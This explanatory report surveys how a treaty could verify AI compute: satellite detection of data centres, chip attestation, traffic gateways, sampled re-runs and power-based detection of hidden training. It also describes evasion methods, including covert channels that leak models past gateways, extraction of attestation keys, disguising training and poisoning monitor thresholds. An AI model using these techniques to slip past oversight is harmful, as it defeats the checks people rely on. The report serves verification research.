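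Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, but this is of limited help because the heaviest traffic during training runs between chips inside the building, where outsiders can't see it. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors may help with an underground site. Someone has to place them nearby, so they can confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a country.

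People who work at a hidden site may be the best source on what goes on inside. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards, anonymous reporting channels and legal protection for whistleblowers. They cite an American programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million to settle the case. Informing on a state that runs a secret data centre would be far more dangerous than informing on a bank, and the state could prevent its staff from contacting a verifier. Regular interviews with all employees would partly solve this problem, because no one would stand out for talking to inspectors.

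The more people know about a site, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each of 200 employees had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 employees it would be 18%. This assumes that they decide independently, which they would not do if they all feared the same punishment. The verifier also needs to check any report, because an informant may be mistaken or have a grudge. Reports are mainly useful for deciding where to point a satellite or request an inspection.

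### The 10,000-chip threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates the smallest site that outsiders can detect. It measures size in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Heavy industry, but on a small building |
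| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Millions of ordinary businesses |

Analysts could spot the largest of these sites by its cooling towers. Its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

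The figure of 10 megawatts is low if it covers the whole site. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts at full load, and its share of the server, network and cooling brings this to roughly 1.4 kilowatts. Ten thousand H100s would need about 14 megawatts, as much as some 12,000 American homes. That is modest for industry. A large aluminium smelter uses several hundred megawatts, and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified have an average capacity of 75 megawatts. Paper mills, chemical plants and some university campuses also draw steady loads of about the same size as the 10,000 chips, so electricity records could narrow the search but could not identify an AI data centre on their own.

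The power demand also depends on the chips. Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 4,000 of them would be enough. At roughly 2 kilowatts each with cooling, they would need only 8 megawatts. As chips improve, smaller and less visible sites will therefore be able to reach a threshold set in H100-equivalents.

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts comes from a single image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built. It found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that the number rests on one analysis and does not establish the smallest detectable site. Intelligence agencies may do better. But if the classifier wrongly flagged even 1% of 100,000 industrial buildings, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 false positives.

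The threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents also applies only to data centres that nobody was trying to hide. The paper concludes that outsiders could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of that size, or even of 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide. This finding is more relevant to a treaty, since a state that builds a forbidden data centre will presumably try to hide it.

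### What outsiders can estimate now

Analysts can estimate how much computing equipment a data centre can hold without entering the site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to count the cooling units on each building and estimate how much heat they could remove. They ruled out one zone because it had very few cooling towers, which left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

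The analysts then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when an object moves between a satellite camera's exposures. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. The analysts inferred from Huawei's estimated chip sales that these three held about 113,000 of its Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

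This method is impressive for finding a large site and judging its rough size, but much less useful for checking a limit. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Huawei could add or remove 10,000 without anyone outside noticing. Satellite images showed cooling equipment, while the chip count came from sales estimates and company disclosures that a state with something to hide would not publish.

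Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, which would have given other states 20 months' warning. A state that put chips into an existing factory would give much less warning. A 60-day training run could also have fallen between images of another building, where the last image before it started up dates from May 2026 and the first one after from August.

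Huawei's chips are less efficient, so a site that uses them draws more power and is easier to spot. The working buildings use an estimated 170 megawatts for computing, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A hidden site with the same chips and the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about 21 megawatts before cooling.

### What the search would miss

Chips that are already dispersed are the biggest gap. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that around a million may remain unaccounted for after analysts have traced what they can, enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each. A register would stop this stock from growing, and the old chips would matter less as they wore out. But more efficient training methods would let a state do more with the chips it still had.

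Small sites are also hard to find. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, but satellite detection only becomes reliable at a size more than 600 times larger. Between those sizes, the verifier would depend almost entirely on the register, purchase records and informants. This gap matters more as developers get better at combining small sites for one training run.

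Location checks can't detect a developer renting chips in another country, because the developer uses them over the internet while the chips stay where the register says they are. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted chip sales to some third-party data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies check who their customers are. A treaty would need similar checks in every country that rents out large numbers of chips, and customers could still hide behind shell companies.

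Many military systems would escape detection simply because they need few chips. A model that recognises vehicles can run on a single chip inside a drone. A server with eight H100s, enough to run a fairly large model, draws about 10 kilowatts and fits in an ordinary equipment room at a headquarters.

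## Checking declared computation from chips, networks and re-run work

A verifier that knows how many chips a data centre holds still has to find out what they computed. The operator declares each job, listing the program, the data, the number of chips and the hours they ran. The verifier can check this list against activity records kept by the chips or network traffic recorded by separate devices, or it can run part of the work again and see whether it gets the same result.

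All three use hashes. A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to work back from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a model's weights without showing the weights. If the operator later presents a different model for inspection, the hashes won't match.

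### Security features inside the chip

AI chips already have security features, which cloud companies use to assure customers that nobody can read or alter their data. A verifier could build on them in three steps:

1. In secure boot, the chip checks the signature on its built-in software as it starts up, and runs only software that the manufacturer has approved.
2. In attestation, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the declared program.
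3. The program then keeps a signed log of what the chip does, for example by recording the hash of the model's weights every hour. The verifier compares the log with the declaration.

Existing products can do the first two steps. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much this kind of protection slows a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Inference slowed by only 1% to 3% when the software was configured well. Training slowed by 10% to 13%, because the chips have to encrypt everything they send each other. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and a large training run can use more than a thousand servers.

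Older chips offer less protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other H100s unencrypted. Partly for that reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judged attestation better suited to small checks on single chips than to whole training runs. The Blackwell results show that attestation can cover at least a full server.

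Signed logs for a treaty are still a research problem. Attestation shows what software a chip loaded at launch, but not what data that software then processed. Baker and colleagues say that confirming which program a chip is running, and where the model and data are, remains an unsolved problem when the operator may be trying to disguise them.

### Why a rival may distrust the chip

Attestation is reliable only if no one else has a copy of the chip's secret key. A cloud customer trusts Nvidia to protect the keys, but the Chinese government would have to consider whether the US government could make Nvidia issue a second copy. American data centres could then produce valid attestations for work they never did.

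A manufacturer could also hide a fault in the chip itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check chip design and production, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state. An attacker might change the chemical treatment of a few transistors or swap one piece of silicon inside the package, and a software update cannot repair either change.

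The inspected state controls the building where its chips run, so it could physically attack even a chip designed to report accurately. The Hacker News (2025) reported in October that researchers had built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, including attestation keys in some cases. With those keys, an attacker could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips and run AI jobs without it.

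*πCreds* (2026) points out that chip vendors leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of AI models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. This is reasonable for a bank that rents chips from a cloud company, but a treaty verifier has to assume the opposite, because the likely attacker owns the chips and has years to work on them.

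Baker and colleagues still value on-chip records because these could show more of a chip's activity than any other method. But they warn that states might have to replace insecure chips to get such records.

### A separate processor in a sealed case

One response is to move record-keeping off the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second, simpler processor between the chip and the outside world. A tamper-proof case would enclose both processors and the chip's memory.

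Everything going in or out of the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could count operations, check which program was running and sign a statement about it. The processors on thousands of chips could exchange signed messages and combine their records into a single claim, for example that training a model took less than an agreed amount of compute. The verifier would learn that the claim was true but not the exact amount. If anyone tried to open the case, sensors would cause the signing key to be erased, and the owner could choose a version that also destroyed the chip.

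Both states would need to trust the guarantee processor, so Petrie and colleagues want its design to be public and its production open to scrutiny by both. Inspectors could take random samples apart to check that they matched the published design. Such openness is easier to imagine for a small standard processor than for a leading AI chip full of trade secrets. The states would also have to agree on a factory long before they could rely on the device.

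The same hardware could also enforce rules. The processor might, for example, block the AI chip unless it received a software update every three months. A state that would accept monitoring might well refuse a device that let others switch off its data centres. Petrie and colleagues therefore also describe a version for verification only, and suggest that changes to any enforced rules should need the approval of several states.

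These guarantees are still at the design stage. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but expect high physical security and good checking software to take several years. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider several routes, including new firmware and reusing the network card that connects a server to the others. An early version might rely on locks, seals and cameras instead of a tamper-proof case.

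Even perfect monitoring hardware could record only the computation, not its purpose. A program that searches for software flaws does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### Recording traffic at the edge of the building

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. They suggest placing a gateway on every cable that connects the AI chips to the outside world. It would work as follows:

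1. The gateway captures all traffic, ideally at a point where the data is not encrypted. Otherwise the operator has to keep the encryption keys for later.
2. It removes places where the operator could hide a message. Each packet of data has a header, and the sender can choose some of the values in it freely. The gateway overwrites them with random numbers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals less.
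3. It hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. Both sides record the time at which each hash arrives.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator looks up the inputs and outputs behind them and sends these to a secure facility, which repeats the work, rebuilds the packets and hashes them again. If the new hash matches the old one, the declared job could have produced that traffic.

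Whoever chose the random numbers in the second step could use them to send a message, so each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. An optical splitter, which is a simple piece of glass with no software to corrupt, lets the operator check the third step. It diverts part of the light in the verifier's cable to the operator, who can see that only hashes are leaving.

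The gateway makes the results of a forbidden job hard to use, though it doesn't stop the job from running. To use a secretly trained model, the operator must either copy it out of the building or run it there and send out its answers. A large model would be too big to hide in the outgoing traffic if the gateway worked perfectly. If the model ran inside, its answers would not match the declared model's when the verifier repeated the work.

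Storing the records would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). In their worst case, the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of records for a year's output. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

Leaks are a bigger problem. When a verifier repeats a model's work, small numerical differences sometimes force it to accept more than one possible next token. The operator could use these choices to encode a secret message, at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the work exactly would prevent most of this leakage.

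Some leaks would remain even then. An operator could blame a faulty chip for an interrupted answer and encode information in the point where it stopped. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this channel could carry about 1,000 bits a day, or roughly 125 characters of text. That is too little to steal a model but enough to report the result of a secret weapons calculation. The operator could also bypass the gateway with a hidden radio or a signal on the power line, so inspectors would have to search the building.

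Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the gateway in software but have not built the device. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The parts are familiar, and the German stock exchange already uses similar equipment to record trades.

### Traffic between the chips

Devices inside the building could record what the chips send each other. This would give a verifier more direct evidence of training, because the chips have to exchange their adjustments to the model's weights after each step. Baker and colleagues think such recorders could work with existing AI chips. But they say it is still an open problem to show from the recordings that a group of chips ran only the declared job.

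Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that doesn't require reading the traffic. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 200 bytes, a group needs to send about 51 megabytes a second to serve its users. Training a model with 100 billion weights across several groups would require them to exchange adjustments to those weights at every step. At two bytes per adjustment, each exchange would take more than an hour over that connection, and a run with 80,000 steps would take about ten years.

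Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips is attractive because inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, developers are learning to exchange training updates less often and to compress them, so a limit that is safe today may not be safe in a few years. The limit also would not constrain models small enough to train within one group.

### Re-running a random sample

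A verifier can re-run a random sample of the declared work, since repeating all of it would require a data centre as large as the one it is checking. If a fraction f of the work segments is false and the verifier re-runs n of them, its chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for missing chips. With f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%.

For a large violation, the verifier would need far fewer checks. In the earlier example of a site that could supply 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, the smallest forbidden job took 2.88 million. An operator who disguised the whole job as permitted work would have to falsify about 13% of the site's hours. If the segments were equally long and covered all the site's hours, checking 21 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was false.

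The operator must commit to its records before it learns which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise it could run only those segments honestly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a working prototype of this procedure for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The operator first agrees with the client on the starting model and the settings. During training, it hashes a record of every step and regularly saves the complete state of the run, including the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. It seals the records when training ends. The auditor then draws steps at random and, for each one, loads the nearest earlier saved state and reruns the training up to that step.

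The prototype caught a false report in a random audit of a model with 7 billion weights, and it caught skipped training steps in targeted checks. Xia and colleagues also tried checking more of the steps with unusual figures in the operator's records. Compared with purely random sampling, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the violation was a changed training setting. But skipped steps mostly looked normal, and in that test the audit took 38% longer. A state that knew the selection rule would presumably choose violations that looked normal, so a treaty verifier should keep much of its sample random.

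Sampling is much less likely to catch small changes. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few pieces of training data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If ten steps were altered in a run of 80,957 steps, the length of the paper's own run, 300 random checks would have less than a 4% chance of hitting any of them.

Re-running also cannot show that a job took as long as the operator claims. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 chip-hours for a job that efficient software could finish in 700. The results will match, and the operator could use the other 300 chip-hours for undeclared work. The verifier must therefore estimate how fast the job could have run, perhaps with the help of power sensors. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, along with detecting programs designed to fool a partial re-run.

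### When honest results differ

Two honest runs of the same program often give slightly different numbers, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

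An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of small units, and the order of addition can change with the type of chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling together. Changing the order can slightly change the rounding error. This sometimes makes a language model choose a different word, and everything after that word may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, asked the same question 1,000 times, gave 80 different answers. A cheating operator could therefore blame rounding when re-run work doesn't match the declared output.

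Verifiers can tolerate small differences between the original and re-run outputs and look for patterns in them. A language model picks each token partly at random, so Karvonen and colleagues had the operator and the verifier use the same random numbers. More than 98% of tokens then matched. Where they didn't, the method measured how far the operator's token was from the verifier's choice and averaged the result over many tokens. It could almost perfectly distinguish the declared model from a cheaper, compressed copy within 300 tokens. When the researchers allowed for several types of chip, the method still caught large changes but missed the smallest ones in one of the three models, unless they scored the differences another way. The code is public and works with widely used software.

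Another option is to record the conditions that determine the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that inference was exactly repeatable when the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the operator had divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the number of requests in each batch were known. Ordinary software needed no changes and did not slow down. A few programs were exceptions because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

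Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the internal calculations of a small language model exactly, so a verifier could check Nvidia chips without owning any. Cankaya estimates that checking a daily sample of 3,200 exchanges with a large model would take at least 30 server processors. If one record in 1,000 was false, the sample would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. So far, the method covers only inference on Nvidia chips.

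Operators can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order. *Vosti* (2026) notes that several widely used inference systems now offer such a mode. With *BlockLock* (2026), which fixes the size and shape of each batch, outputs matched in all 1,336 test conditions. But Cankaya points out that if the output no longer depends on the number of requests in a batch, it can't reveal undeclared requests. A treaty might do better to require software whose output does depend on that number.

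Training is harder to repeat than inference, but it is possible. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly. Donaghy and colleagues trained a whole model so that anyone can repeat any step on a different kind of machine, even a home computer, and get an identical result. The model is small, with 1.6 billion weights, and training took about five times as long as with ordinary software. Few governments would accept that slowdown for all their AI work. Exact repetition on the same type of chip should slow training much less, since different machines don't have to produce identical results.

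### Keeping the work secret

Re-running a job requires the model, the data and the code, and in the system built by Xia and colleagues, the auditor sees all three. That is fine for a company checking its own contractor, but a state would be unlikely to show them to a rival.

Writers on AI verification therefore propose a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both states have examined and guard. The operator would bring the selected records there, the cluster would repeat the work and compare hashes, and only a pass or fail result would leave the building. Both sides could then watch the data being erased. The cluster would act as an information barrier, like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory.

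The verifier might fear that rigged chips in the trusted cluster would report a match even when there was none, while the inspected state might fear that they would store or transmit its secrets. Exact repetition helps with the first fear, because processors from two suppliers should give the same hash. To address the second, the states could put a gateway on the trusted cluster as well. They could also keep the cluster physically isolated, which is more practical for a small building than for a site with 100,000 chips.

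Nobody has yet built a trusted cluster for this purpose. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort, with special-purpose devices in the data centres and one shared facility for checking.

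Hashes protect secrets only when there are too many possibilities to guess. A model's weights meet this condition, but a single token does not, because a typical model chooses from about 200,000 tokens. A verifier could hash every one in advance and look up which token matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend combining at least ten tokens in each hash, or hashing 100 packets together. The number of hashes would still show the verifier roughly how busy the data centre was, which a military operator might want to hide.

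Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the trusted cluster, because they let an operator show that a computation was correct without revealing the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a test on a model with 70 billion weights, in which an ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds without access to the weights. But producing the answer and the proof took almost 14 hours, and the proof covered only five of the computation's 163 parts. If only one part were false, a random choice of five would miss it 97% of the time.

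## Detecting undeclared training from power measurements

Re-running declared work depends on records that the operator supplies. A power meter can give the verifier independent evidence, because chips draw electricity whenever they compute and a meter outside the chip doesn't rely on the chip's own readings. Four studies from June to November 2026 tested whether electrical measurements can reveal undeclared training. All four detected undisguised training nearly every time. Some disguises cut detection by half or more, and none of the studies measured a real data centre.

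### Why training shows up in the power supply

Chips that train a model together must all exchange their adjustments before any can start the next step. They draw close to full power while computing and much less while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to even out these swings, puts the drop at 80% for an H100. The power draw of a job with 50,000 chips might fall from 35 megawatts to 7 and climb back at every step.

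Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a cycle that repeats about once a second, with computation taking 55% to 80% of each cycle. Real runs vary more; *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of power swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds.

Such rhythms also appear on the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, describe a yearlong record from the American utility Dominion that shows a data-centre workload cycling every 2.5 seconds. Observers first mistook the cycling for a grid-stability problem. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists a data centre in the Midwest with disturbances once a second. Both cases show that a rhythm at the expected speed can pass through a building's electrical equipment to the grid, though neither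 proves that training was the cause.

Power use during inference varies irregularly because a server handles many users' requests together, adding new ones and dropping finished ones at every step. Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. It also includes a stage that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the weights. Memory speed limits this stage, so the chip draws less power, which produces a recognisable dip.

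When several sites share one training job, they follow the same cycle. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes looking for this cycle in data that grid operators already collect. This could help detect scattered groups of chips that each look unremarkable, provided the cycle shows in the power they draw from the grid.

### Learning what training looks like

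One way to build a detector is to train a classifier, a program that learns from collected examples to tell permitted work from prohibited work.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at about 10 million readings a second, while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models or did one of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier first labels a recording as AI or non-AI work, then labels the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing "training". Accuracy was still 95% at about 38,000 readings a second, so a much slower probe would also work.

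In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself. They recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged 3% of other work, a false-alarm rate too high for continuous monitoring unless the verifier combines many readings. When they left one type of chip out of the examples the classifier learned from, it still correctly classified more than 99% of undisguised work on that type. This is encouraging, because a verifier will not have examples from every chip. But all nine types were Nvidia's, so the result is weak evidence about Huawei's chips.

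A more basic weakness of telemetry is that it passes through software the operator controls. If the operator forges the readings, no classifier can help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings, which brings back the problem of trusting the chip. An outside probe avoids this problem, but inspectors have to install and guard it.

### Recording what is permitted

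Alternatively, the verifier can record only the permitted work and flag anything that looks different. It then doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this design with 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. The declared activities were running a small language model to read prompts or generate text, and sitting idle. A program trained only on recordings of these activities scored each five-second stretch by how unusual it looked. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of their stretches exceeded. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive stretches exceeded the threshold, so that a single odd reading would not trigger it.

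On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 training episodes hidden among declared inference. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. In the others, the alarm came on after a median of 3 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. Less than half an hour of it was text generation, which was too little for Kimpson to rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour during such work.

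A classifier that Kimpson fitted to power measurements from the same chip also detected all 188 episodes, with three false alarms during text generation. But classifiers can fail on permitted work that was not in their training data. Gargiulo and Kulp had published two classifiers, and one of them labelled all of Kimpson's prompt-reading as training.

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows that the chip did undeclared work, but not that the work was AI training. The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which triggers an investigation but does not prove a breach. The monitor therefore suits an agreement that requires states to declare every kind of work at a site. That duty is much heavier than a promise not to train AI, and would be hard to meet at a data centre that rents chips to thousands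 of customers.

### When the reference recording is wrong

In Kimpson's design, some reference recordings train the program to recognize declared work, and the rest set the alarm threshold. If a declared activity is missing from both sets, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip performs it. When the recordings covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. Inspectors would soon notice and make new recordings.

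They would get no such warning if an activity was missing only from the teaching set. The program then treats the activity as highly unusual, and the threshold rises until the activity triggers no alarm. If the threshold rises far enough, hidden training triggers no alarm either. Kimpson produced this failure by teaching the program only text generation while including idle time in the threshold set. The monitor missed all 188 episodes, yet it looked even better than the working one because it raised no alarms on declared text generation or idle time.

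An operator could cause a similar failure deliberately by training while inspectors made the threshold recordings. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden run.

Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the monitor that had never learned idle time, which flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, but not the one with 90 seconds of training in its threshold set, which still flagged more than 99%. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with work that resembles disguised training as closely as possible.

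Kimpson also wants inspectors to witness the recordings, but someone standing beside a server cannot see what it is computing. The verifier would need other evidence, perhaps from re-running the recorded work on a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues suggested recording the reference on the verifier's own chips, but the reference would then have to match the operator's chips closely. Warhead inspectors who compare weapons with a template face much the same problem, because they first have to know that the template is genuine.

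A reference may also not hold from day to day. In a rough check, references made from a few minutes of text generation on one day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. References made from recordings on several days flagged less than 1%, although the two tests used different rules.

### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be a huge task at a site with 100,000 of them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether a single meter on the building's power supply might be enough. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated a facility running one large job and eight small ones. The large job took 90% of the power for AI work and was either training or inference.

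The main difficulty is that the rhythm of training wanders. If one chip overheats and slows down, all the others have to wait for it. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% of those with a moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving signal. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then finds the path through the frames with the highest value of

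V = (S − J) / N.

S is the sum, over all frames, of how far the signal rises above the typical level, measured on a logarithmic scale. J is the total change in frequency between frames, in steps of one-sixteenth of a cycle per second, and N is the number of frames. A real training rhythm scores well because it is strong and its frequency changes slowly. A path through random noise scores lower because the signals along it are weaker and its jumps in frequency are penalized.

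With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, even when the rhythm drifted a lot. That was within four percentage points of the best possible result on the simulated data. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, or about 3.4 if it filters out fast variations first.

The meter must also average each reading over no more than half a second. Suppose a job repeatedly draws 35 megawatts for 0.7 seconds and then 7 megawatts for 0.3 seconds. Its average over any full second is 26.6 megawatts, so a meter that averages over one second shows a flat line. In the simulation, one-second averaging reduced detection to 32%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes built-in rack sensors that average over one second, so a verifier would probably have to bring its own meters.

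The method finds any steady cycle in the range it searches, whatever the cause. Processing a large batch of stored requests can produce one, as can a chip's power management, which caused a cycle every two to three seconds on one Nvidia A100. The verifier would have to list the known cycles at each site, much as gravitational-wave researchers list the signals their own instruments produce.

### When operators try to hide

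The researchers also tested disguised training. The table shows how often their detectors caught the hardest disguise without any examples of it to learn from.

| Study | Kinds of disguise tested | Detection of the hardest one |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 4 | 48–88% of recordings |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 20 | 43–87%, against operators who had studied the detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | 8 | 27% of five-minute periods; 87% of runs within a day |
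| Kimpson | 5 | At least 99.9% of five-second stretches |

After being given examples of a disguise, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected it every time. But a state would presumably keep its best disguise secret until needed, so it is safer to rely on the lower figures. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that raised detection of their hardest case to at least 98%, but they designed it for that disguise, so it may not work on others. Kimpson's figure is high partly because the tests were easier, leaving out the kind of disguise that had worked best in the two classifier studies. None of the disguises in these studies adapted to the monitor.

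Hiding training reduced its speed by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments. In the facility simulation, the most effective disguises made the model learn less from the same amount of work, without slowing the chips down. In trials with a small model, the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a leading model. If it were 93%, the forbidden job of 2.88 million chip-hours in the earlier example would take almost 5.6 million, and the operator would have to account for all of them.

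Watching for longer also helps, but only up to a point. Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive five-minute periods, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Against the most effective disguise, they caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. But in 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so this test would probably never have caught them.

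### How much work a power reading can exclude

A verifier may also want to know how much computation took place, whatever its kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that total energy use is a poor measure of this, because the energy per operation varies widely. On an A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even within one common format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

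If the verifier trusts that the declared work really ran, the amount of hidden work that the energy reading cannot exclude is at most

[(a − b) × D + E] / h.

D is the number of declared operations, and a and b are the most and least energy each might have used. E is the uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computing, and h is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Here a − b is 1.09 picojoules and h is 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation leaves enough unexplained energy for about two hidden ones.

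The chip also needs time to do the hidden work. With both limits taken into account, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a format that the chip processes faster. This worst case may not be achievable, but the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity in experiments.

The worst case falls to 34% if the verifier can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip lower it to 5.9%. But the verifier has no practical way yet to observe the clock speed, and without it the worst case stays at about 100% even if the verifier re-runs the work.

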